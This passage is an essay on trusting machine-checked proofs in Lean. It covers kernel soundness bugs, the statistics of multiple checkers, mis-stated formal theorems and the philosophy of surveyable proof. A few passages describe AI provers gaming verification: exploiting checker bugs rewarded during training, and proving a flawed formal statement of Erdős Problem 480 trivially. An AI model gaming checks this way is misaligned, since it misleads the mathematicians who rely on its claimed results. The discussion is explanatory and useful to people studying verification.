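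The nanoda fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported, was fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both faults were found around the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

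Unlike Hulin's bug, this one could be exploited even against comparator. Lean (2026) therefore advised anyone checking proofs that might be malicious to update nanoda as well as Lean. The official kernel's fault also affected lean4lean, because Carneiro had ported the relevant code from that kernel.

The developers then went over the rest of the kernel. The next major version came out on 10 August, and Lean (2026) lists 12 changes that fix or strengthen the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Five of the 12 fixed definite soundness problems, and two of those problems affected people who used comparator. A sixth fixed a possible soundness problem, and the other six were precautions or minor corrections.

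After Anthropic released its Fermat formalisation, the security company Trail of Bits published a spoof proof of the same theorem, short enough to fit in a margin, that Lean seemed to accept. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the company's researchers found the underlying fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. In one extreme case, a Lean function for cutting up text gave one answer under its mathematical definition and another when run as compiled code. Together, the two answers implied that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

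The kernel was working correctly. The spoof used an optional feature that lets an author run compiled code and take the result as proof. This is convenient for long calculations, but it means the compiler must be trusted too, and Lean marks this by adding an axiom to the theorem's list. The spoof's list therefore had four axioms instead of the standard three. Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof, which found only the standard three, would have revealed the extra axiom. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the fault about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

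Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Carneiro's preprint cites a public list of critical bugs in Rocq. Lawrence Paulson, who works on Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he declines to gloat because people have found such bugs in Isabelle as well.

### How much a second checker adds

A bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A second checker gives more protection the less likely it is to share a bug with the first.

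Suppose that two checkers each miss one false proof in 1,000. If their faults are completely independent, both will miss the same false proof once in 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's faults are also in the other. The shared faults alone let a false proof past both checkers once in 10,000 cases. In general, if each checker misses a fraction *p* of false proofs and a share *s* of those misses comes from common faults, both fail in a fraction of roughly

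*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

of cases. With *p* = 1/1,000 and *s* = 1/10, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. A modest overlap has made joint failure about a hundred times as common. A third checker with the same common faults would barely help, because it leaves the first term unchanged. Cutting the overlap from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce joint failures to about one in 90,000.

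Those figures are invented, but the Lean Kernel Arena shows that checkers do share faults. The nine entries that accepted invalid proofs made 29 such mistakes. Spread evenly over the 97 tests, that would be about one mistake for every three tests, but six of the nine entries accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six are versions of a single program, and some tests are harder than others, but real checkers can also share code and find the same cases difficult. Programmers know that shared ancestry matters. The arena's page on the checker kiota describes it as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork".

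A more basic problem is that the calculation treats false proofs as if they arrived at random, like typing errors, when an AI system may try thousands of variations until one passes. If each false attempt has a chance *q* of getting past both checkers, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in 10,000, a system that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting a false proof accepted. With fully independent checkers, it would need a million attempts for the same chance.

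Even this is too optimistic if the system learns from its failures. When developers train a model by rewarding it for every proof that Lean accepts, they also reward it for exploiting a bug, since the reward doesn't depend on why the proof passed. Once the model has found a bug, it can use it to get false proofs accepted almost every time, even if a random error would rarely have triggered it.

Independent checkers also give less protection against a search for faults than against random errors. The Collatz file got past both checkers even though their faults were unrelated. Random errors would almost never trigger both faults at once, but someone who knows about both can write a single file that exploits them. A second checker still helps, because an attacker then has to find two faults that are open at the same time and combine them. How much it helps depends on how hard faults are to find,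 and AI models are making them easier to find.

A checker written after a proof has been published is especially useful because nobody could have tuned the proof to get past it, though it could still share a fault with earlier programs. Alpöge's files have not changed since 20 November, so each checker written since then that accepts them adds some evidence that they are correct.

### Who checks the checker?

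Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued against machine verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis claimed that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. One of their objections is that machine checking only moves the problem, because if a program checks the proof, something has to check the program, then the compiler that built it, and so on without end.

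They support this with a lecture that the computer scientist Ken Thompson published in 1984. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it secretly inserts a back door into other programs, and reinserts the alteration whenever somebody compiles a clean copy of the compiler. Every program's source code can then look harmless. So someone who reads all the source code of Lean's kernel and finds no fault still hasn't ruled out a fault in the compiled program.

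DeMillo and Lipton are right that no software stack is beyond doubt. They quote Lean's home page as promising that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but Gödel's theorem and the summer's bugs both rule out that claim. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected contradiction in a shared library makes everything that depends on it worthless.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura reports in his post-mortem that the two faults were unrelated and that nanoda had checked the part the kernel missed. Lean4lean would have been a better example. They also say that a mathematician who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the language model that wrote it, but the purpose of a kernel is to remove the need for that trust. Finally, they cite OpenAI's withdrawal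 of several faulty manuscripts without saying whether any were among the 162 that Lean had checked, and errors in the others would not be evidence against the checker.

In an interview published in October, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, De Moura says it is valid to ask whether Lean has bugs and whether people can trust it. He answers that community members ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. In the post-mortem, he argues that even the Collatz case supports independent checking, because a false proof needed two separate bugs to get through.

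This is a good answer to the worry about accidental errors, but it is less convincing for proofs found by search, since the Collatz file exploited two separate bugs. However, it worked only against an out-of-date version of nanoda, and anyone using the current version would have caught it before Lean's developers knew their kernel had a fault.

The variety of checkers also weakens Thompson's objection. A corrupted C++ compiler could compromise the official kernel, but it would have to interfere separately with checkers built with Rust, Haskell or C# tools. One entry in the arena, con-agua, needs no ordinary compiler because it is written in assembly language, which corresponds almost line by line to the processor's instructions. Variety doesn't end the regress, since these programs may still run on the same kind of processor and follow the same rules. But a false theorem would have to get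 past checkers built with many different tools, and critics who doubt the existing checkers can write their own.

Human refereeing also has a regress, because nobody certifies the referees. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, the twelve referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture reported after four years that they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Re-examining it would have required people to repeat years of work. By contrast, when programmers fix a bug in a checker, anyone with a large enough computer can quickly recheck old proofs with the corrected version, even ones as long as Alpöge's.

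## Whether the formal statement says what people mean

Rechecking a proof with a corrected checker cannot fix a badly written theorem, because the checker tests the proof against the theorem as written, not against the question the author wanted to answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that proving a weakened version of a conjecture doesn't settle the original.

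### How a wrong statement gets past Lean

No number has a reciprocal of zero. If 1/*x* were 0, multiplying both sides by *x* would give 1 = 0. Yet Lean accepts this theorem about ℚ, the rational numbers:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

As with the even numbers, the proof pairs a number, here 0, with a proof that 1/0 = 0, which the command `simp` finds. Mathlib defines any number divided by zero to be zero. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because Mathlib's rule that *x* × (1/*x*) = 1 applies only when *x* is not zero. The theorem is true of division as Mathlib defines it, but most readers would take it to mean something else. To ask the ordinary question, an author would add the condition `x ≠ 0`, and Lean could then prove that no such number exists.

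Library authors choose these defaults for convenience. A Lean function must return a value for every member of its input type, so excluding zero would require a special type for non-zero numbers and a proof, for every division, that the divisor belongs to it. Loeffler and Stoll call the defaults "junk values" and note that Isabelle and Rocq also set 1/0 to 0. Subtraction can mislead readers in a similar way. Lean's natural numbers don't go below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0.

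A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Lean will accept a proof that every number both smaller and larger than 5 equals 100. Such a contradiction is harder to notice when it is inside a definition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean, gives an example about polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The code required an odd coefficient for every power of *x*. But in 3*x* + 5, the coefficient of *x*² is 0, which is even, and every polynomial has zero coefficients like this above its highest power. No polynomial met the definition, so Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about all such polynomials.

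*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes the same failure in an early attempt to use Isabelle to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes. No number satisfied the definition of "prime", so the formal theorem did not apply to any numbers.

### Mis-stated open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. AI provers have since revealed that the wording of several was still wrong.

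Problem 728 concerns factorials, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. In its original wording, it takes any positive numbers ε and *C* and asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* that meet three conditions:

- *a* and *b* are both greater than ε*n*;
- *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!;
- *a* + *b* is greater than *n* + *C* log *n*.

If ε is less than 1, setting *b* = *n* gives a trivial answer. Both products are then *a*! *n*!, so the first divides the second, and *a* can be arbitrarily large.

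The interesting case is when *a* + *b* is only slightly larger than *n*. The corrected formal statement therefore covers only small values of ε and adds an upper limit of *n* + *C*′ log *n* on *a* + *b*. With *b* = *n*, this limit keeps *a* below *C*′ log *n*, which is less than the required ε*n* once *n* is large, so the trick fails. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the intended reading was unclear when people began giving the problem to AI systems. In January 2026 Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof, and people came to regard the problem as fully resolved.

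Aristotle's proof of Problem 124, two months earlier, was less satisfying. Boris Alexeev, who ran the program, believed that the formal statement was faithful to the text on Bloom's website. But Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle proved the easier one, from 1997, and its proof does not appear to apply to the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind both times and miswritten it. If so, a perfect translation into Lean would not have helped, because the mistake was in Erdős's own wording.

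With Problem 480, the mistake was in the formal version, and Baez reports that Aristotle exploited it to find a trivial proof.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies the 291 mis-stated problems that its contributors have corrected:

| What went wrong | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation misrepresented the problem | 140 | A condition in the text is missing from the code |
| The translator overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 | The polynomials with odd coefficients |
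| The text relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The question was only about large numbers |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "exactly" |
| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
| The original text was mathematically wrong | 1 | Problem 728 |

About 87 per cent of these errors arose in translation. Many more may remain undetected. When the project audited 100 of its statements, none of them open problems, at least 14 did not faithfully state the original problem. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get undeserved credit for proving them.

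Such mistakes also happen in careful work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, cite one that a reader found in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. Hales showed that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *c* can differ between packings. The intended theorem has a single *c* for all packings. The weaker result still implies the traditional conjecture, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero for each packing as the ball grows, but no proof checker would have detected the difference.

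### The regress argument

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can close the gap between a formal statement and the question behind it, however good the tools become. Adapting an argument that James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988, they reason as follows:

1. A mechanical check of whether two things match needs both of them in formal language.
2. The question mathematicians have in mind is not in formal language. They pass it on through papers, seminars, examples and use.
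3. To check a formal statement S against that question mechanically, somebody must therefore write the question formally, as S′.
4. But whether S′ is faithful to the question is the problem they started with.
5. So either the checking never ends, or it ends when a person judges, with no further mechanical check, that a formal statement means what people intended.

The argument succeeds if a "mechanical check" means a formal proof. Nobody can prove in Lean that a Lean statement matches an English sentence, because the English sentence isn't an expression in Lean.

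However, its first step isn't true of language models, which can read English and Lean side by side. The Formal Conjectures team already uses Google's Gemini to compare formal statements with their sources and flag discrepancies for people to review. The regress therefore ends in a judgement about informal meaning, but a person doesn't necessarily have to make that judgement.

Kallel and El Louadi give a partial answer when they discuss autoformalisation. Developers score automatic translations against pairs of informal and formal statements that people have matched, so the scores depend on human judgement. A model that judges faithfulness depends on it too, because people have to test its reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of competent mathematicians, whose use of a conjecture gives it its meaning. A model could do much of the reading, but people would still set the standard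 for faithfulness.

The argument also leaves open how hard the final judgement is. It is easy to see that `2 + 2 = 4` is a faithful translation. For research mathematics, the practical aim is to make that judgement as short and easy as possible.

### Making the last judgement easier

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is a good example, partly because its first version had a flaw. The version David Loeffler announced was that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. It didn't exclude *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must return one in Lean. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this junk value happened to be zero, 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

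Nobody had chosen the junk value. It came from an earlier step of the definition, which subtracts 1/(1 − *s*). At *s* = 1 this is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0. Loeffler and Stoll found, after a "lengthy and quite delicate computation", that ζ(1) in Mathlib is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Because this isn't zero, the first version was equivalent to RH, by luck. The version now in Mathlib excludes 1 explicitly. Loeffler and Stoll warn that after a less lucky mistake, an AI system might exploit an uninteresting corner case and leave mathematicians believing that it had settled the real conjecture.

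Readers can trust the definition now because Loeffler and Stoll proved theorems about it. They derived Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, his product formula over the primes, and the equation that relates ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*). They also proved that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it extends smoothly to every other complex number except 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who understands these two theorems doesn't need to follow the definition, which is a long, indirect construction using theta functions.

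Most definitions have no such theorem, but smaller tests can still catch mistakes. A test stating that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition, because the statement could not have been proved under that definition. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 test statements of this kind. Sidharth Hariharan, who co-leads a project to formalise results on sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that some errors stay hidden "till you try something very bizarre or very deep". DeDeo and Duede conclude that confidence in a definition comes from accumulated evidence, as it does for an empirical claim.

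Shared libraries help because each new use of a definition tests it again. But DeDeo and Duede argue that once thousands of theorems depend on a definition, changing it takes a lot of work, even if it suits new work badly.

#### Equivalents and rival versions

Another safeguard, which Sutherland also used on Alpöge's proof, is to check whether a proof yields known equivalents of the conjecture. For example, Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes is equivalent to RH but can be stated without the zeta function. If someone derives that bound from a Lean proof of RH, a reader can check the formal statement of the bound without looking at Mathlib's zeta function. This derivation is enough for a claimed proof, even if the original formal statement was stronger than intended. A claimed disproof needs the reverse derivation, from the known equivalent to the formal statement, because refuting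 a statement that is too strong leaves the real conjecture open.

Another check is to compare formal statements of the same conjecture that two teams wrote separately. Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a formal statement of RH in 2020 using the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges for more values of *s* than the original sum. If a Lean proof showed that their statement is equivalent to Loeffler and Stoll's, then for any mistake in one, the other would have to contain an equivalent mistake. Loeffler and Stoll wrote in 2025 that they had not attempted such a proof.

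Sometimes two versions differ because the informal claim was imprecise. Erdős conjectured that *n* points in the plane have at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs at distance exactly one, for some constant *C*. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a proof by Alpöge that no constant works. According to the listing, this is weaker than another formal version of "the conjecture is false", in which the exponent must exceed 1 by a fixed amount. The stronger version implies the weaker one because *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed amount, but a proof of the weaker version doesn't establish the stronger one. Both can be described as "the conjecture is false", so anyone relying on that description has to find out which version has been proved.

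#### Comparing a proof with an agreed target

Once people agree on a formal statement, the tool comparator can check a submitted proof against it. It needs a challenge file, in which someone the user trusts has written the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their challenge file for Alpöge's proof imports only Mathlib, so none of its definitions can come from his code.

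A formal statement is most valuable as a target for proof if people agree on it before anyone has a proof, because nobody can then adjust it to fit. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its existing statements have served as such targets for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, and for a solution of the Hopf problem in geometry. OpenAI also used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, with only technical changes.

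A new theorem has no earlier statement to compare the formal one with. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (August 2026) came with a Lean proof that states its main theorems twice, once in the project's own files and once in Comparator's format, using only Mathlib. Readers can check the claims in the shorter Comparator version without studying the rest of the code, but they still have to judge whether it states the theorems correctly.

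### Why the burden is uneven

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (December 2025) asked other Lean users what they should require of people who claim to have solved an open problem. He wanted clear guidance for newcomers, more testing of Comparator, and agreed formal statements of the problems. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn whether it worked. He thought people had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis thoroughly enough for that.

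Timothy Chow replied that a famous conjecture is the easier case, and that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, even with an honest and helpful author. Glazer admitted that the best advice for such a referee was probably to "consult a Lean expert". In the same discussion, Alexeev called misstated theorems the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

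The difference depends largely on which definitions already exist. The formal statement of RH is short because Mathlib has the zeta function. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another million-dollar problem, equates two quantities associated with an elliptic curve. Buzzard pointed out in the thread about Problem 124 that Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone stating the conjecture would have had to define both first, and somebody else would have had to check the definitions.

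Kallel and El Louadi measured this burden in ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so someone checking what the results mean can ignore more than 99 per cent of the code. But the 38 theorem statements rest on 218 definitions written for the release. One file needs three of them and another needs 60. The file on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP.

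Suppose that each unreviewed definition has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that matters, and the mistakes are independent. A statement that uses three such definitions has about a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, and one that uses 60 has about a 45 per cent chance. The real rates are unknown, but even a short statement can be wrong if a definition it relies on contains a mistake.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest that authors use library definitions wherever they exist. They say OpenAI's files import Mathlib but don't use its definitions of the main concepts. This criticism may be too harsh, since Mathlib lacks many of the concepts that research problems need, as Buzzard's example shows.

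The main example is OpenAI's claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them. The formal statement has 223 lines and 22 new definitions. Reading it takes an afternoon, but certifying that it matches the conjecture could take days and requires a specialist who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI described the release as "agent-reviewed" in its own records, which suggests but doesn't prove that no human expert had certified the statement.

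Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lack a property the conjecture requires, namely that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Four weeks later people were still arguing about it. Kallel and El Louadi treat the dispute as one a formal proof could not settle, but they also say the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If they are right about the statement, Lean has checked that the groups have the property, and the criticism can be correct only if the checkers failed.

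The same file's definition of Kazhdan's property (T) is a better reason for doubt. Property (T) places a condition on every representation of a group, but OpenAI's version covers only representations on spaces from one of Lean's universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types. A condition on fewer representations is easier to satisfy, so the formal definition might admit groups that don't have property (T). The restriction may well make no difference, but only someone who knows the subject can tell.

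### Whether a formal proof supports an informal one

A machine-checked proof of a faithful formal statement shows that a theorem is true, but not that any particular informal proof of it works. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose *N* is the largest prime, and let *M* be *N*! + 1. No number from 2 to *N* divides *M*, so *M* must be a prime larger than *N*, according to the argument. But if *N* is 5, then *M* is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem has a proof in Lean, but this argument is still wrong. The correct version shows only that *M* has a prime factor larger than *N*.

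DeDeo and Duede set two conditions for saying that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one. The formal statement must represent the theorem adequately, and the formal proof must track the steps of the informal argument. They consider tracking much harder to judge, since commands that search for a proof can take routes that people find mysterious. Human formalisers make tracking easier to judge by splitting an argument into many small claims. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture has 17 labelled results, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each with a formal statement that a reader can compare with the original.

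A reader can look for three kinds of evidence that the two proofs match: a shared structure, a step-by-step translation of one into the other, and ways that each helps to explain the other. DeDeo and Duede expect AI tools to weaken the last two kinds. This will matter when somebody writes a full prose account of Alpöge's proof. The checks on the Lean code won't cover that account, and readers could miss a gap in it because they already know that the theorem is true.

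## Whether anyone can know a theorem from a proof nobody has read

Readers of such an account could already know the theorem only if people can gain knowledge from a proof nobody has read. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. Their proof seemed to fail an older standard, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

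### Surveyability and the four colour theorem

Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his remark that "only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'". Two copies may differ in handwriting or ink, but people must be able to tell for certain whether they are the same proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, adds that a surveyable proof doesn't have to be short or easy, as long as people can recognise and reproduce it. Later writers usually also require that a person can go through the proof and check it as a whole.

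The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties.

The usual strategy is to suppose that some map needs five colours and look at the smallest such map. If it contains a country with three neighbours, merging that country with one of them gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the two countries are separated again, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the country in the middle, so the original map didn't need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it. To prove the theorem,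 they need a list of reducible arrangements such that any smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one.

Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 with only four arrangements on the list, in which a country has two, three, four or five neighbours. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the argument fails for five. Appel and Haken, working with John Koch, replaced that case with 1,834 larger arrangements. To test each one, the computer had to consider the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The largest rings had 14 countries and could be coloured in 199,291 ways, counting colourings as the same if they differ only by swapping colours throughout.

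The computer ran for more than a month, according to Duede and Davey (2024) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The hard part of its task was showing that each of the 1,834 arrangements was reducible. Duede and Davey describe the task as finding a four-colouring for each one, which would have been easy.

People also did much of the proof by hand. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that this part involved about ten thousand neighbourhoods of countries and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work. He adds that nobody seemed worried about mistakes in it. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found an error in the hand-checked part. Appel and Haken responded in 1986 with a routine for correcting such errors, and argued that this one did not threaten the result. Appel also recalled that when Haken's son gave a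 talk about the proof at Berkeley, listeners over 40 could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. Soon afterwards one of them, Robin Thomas, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq that covered the list and the reducibility of every arrangement on it. He wrote the case-checking programs inside Coq and proved them correct, so people had to trust Coq instead of software written for this one problem.

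### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof had changed what mathematical knowledge is. His argument comes to this:

1. Knowing a theorem by proof, in the traditional sense, requires a surveyable proof.
2. Nobody can survey the part of the four colour proof that the computer carried out.
3. Belief in that part therefore rests on the claim that carefully written programs, run on good machines, give true results.
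4. This claim is empirical, like the claim that a telescope or a thermometer works.
5. People therefore know the four colour theorem partly on the basis of an experiment.

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification doesn't rest on observation, and a posteriori or empirical if it does. Tymoczko thought that people knew the four colour theorem, but concluded that it was the first mathematical proposition they knew a posteriori. Stuart Shanker went further in 1987 and claimed that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to a problem rather than proved a theorem.

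The argument depends on what "survey" means. Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko uses it to mean sometimes taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes checking every step, and sometimes doing the calculations by hand. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. In their view, people can survey the four colour proof globally but not locally.

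The same is true of some much longer computer proofs. Marijn Heule and his collaborators solved the Pythagorean triples problem in 2016 with a 200-terabyte proof, which Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* calls the longest up to then. Nobody could read it, but its authors knew why their division into cases covered every possibility.

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, it was a harder case than the four colour theorem. Nobody had checked each step in person, and not even Alpöge could explain the whole plan. If Tymoczko's argument works for the four colour theorem, it therefore works at least as well here, and the reply has to rest on the checking. People can still survey the rules that the checkers apply and understand why a theorem follows if every line obeys them, even when they know nothing about the lines themselves.

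### Does knowledge require a survey?

Mathematicians already accept theorems whose proofs no single person has read in full. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, fills more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, had no full proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published about 1,200 pages on it in 2004.

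Even someone who reads a short paper alone doesn't have the whole argument in mind at once. By page 40, she relies on remembering that she checked the lemma on page 3. The longer the proof, the less reliable a complete reading is. Suppose a careful reader misjudges one line in 10,000. She has a 95 per cent chance of reading a 500-line proof without a mistake, but she would make about 1,700 mistakes in the 17 million lines of Alpöge's code. Someone who spent eight years reading the whole proof would still have less reason to trust her own verdict than a checker's. A checker applies the same procedure to every line, so its mistakes don't build up with length in the same way. A longer proof is only more likely to contain a case that the checker's programmers got wrong.

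Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow. This is a good answer to Shanker but doesn't fully answer Tymoczko, who could agree that the computer had produced an ordinary proof and still ask how anybody knows that it did.

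Tymoczko's defenders could also weaken the first premise to require only that somebody has surveyed each part of a proof. The completed classification of finite simple groups probably meets this standard, and the computer's part of the four colour proof doesn't. But most mathematicians who use the classification have read very little of it, so they rely on other people's reports. It is hard to see why a stranger's report should give them knowledge when a well-tested program's can't, unless there is something special about trusting people.

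### Calculation or experiment

Wittgenstein insisted that a calculation is not an experiment. Shelley Stillwell, in a 1992 paper that Secco and Pereira discuss, explains the difference partly by what happens when each is repeated. Scientists who repeat an experiment and get a different result may have learned something about the world, but if someone repeats a calculation and gets a different result, at least one of the two attempts contains a mistake.

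By this test, Appel and Haken's computer was calculating. If a second run had given a different result for one of the arrangements, they would have looked for a fault in the program or the machine rather than conclude that the arrangement's reducibility had changed. But a person still needs some reason to think that a particular run was free of such faults, and this was Tymoczko's concern.

In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that this reason is empirical but denied that it was new. They argued that anyone convinced by a long multiplication on paper must also believe that it contains no slips and that she has read the answer correctly. These are beliefs about marks on a page. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, mathematics has always had an empirical element, and the computer made it more obvious. Their argument is strongest for long calculations, and it is less clear that someone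 who sees at once why the sum of two even numbers is even relies on any such belief.

Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know a theorem only a posteriori when its proof depends on a large computation. But he thinks a computer's report may deserve more trust than a person's report of an ordinary deductive proof. He therefore distinguishes the kind of knowledge from the degree of certainty, which Tymoczko tended to conflate. Tymoczko thought that mathematics would lose its claim to be more certain than natural science if it admitted experiments, but this doesn't follow on Prawitz's view.

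Appel gave a more practical reply in 1984, saying that a worried reader could write a similar program, type in the same inputs and run it. He called such a proof "easily replicable". Alpöge's proof is easier to replicate than Appel's was, since anyone can copy the files exactly, and one independent checker took about three minutes to check them. If Wittgenstein's test required only exact reproduction, a Lean export would pass more easily than most handwritten proofs. Wittgenstein probably wouldn't have been satisfied, because he was describing something people do with proofs, and people can't recognise the same 17 million lines twice without a machine to compare them.

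### Burge on memory and machines

In 1998 Tyler Burge challenged the idea that when a computer does a proof, our evidence for the theorem is about computers. He compared relying on a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician who recalls proving a lemma this morning uses it without adding a premise that her memory is reliable. Duede and Davey point out that if she had to add one, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories.

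Burge calls memory "purely preservative" when it plays this part. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge means memory keeps a belief available without adding to its justification. Burge says the same about the perception involved in understanding what another person tells us. He later extended his account of testimony to computer-aided proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*.

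Burge also distinguishes justification from entitlement. A person has a justification for a belief if she can cite good reasons for it. Burge thinks people can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any reasons, according to *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A child who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 is entitled to use it, even if she has never thought about whether her memory is reliable.

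Burge holds that a computer can serve reasoning as memory does. A thermometer can't, because trusting one involves more than reasoning. Appel and Haken's program carried out their own method, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which arrangement it was testing and what stage it had reached. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Burge concludes that Appel and Haken were entitled to accept its output a priori, without first needing evidence that it was working, unless they had reason to think something had gone wrong.

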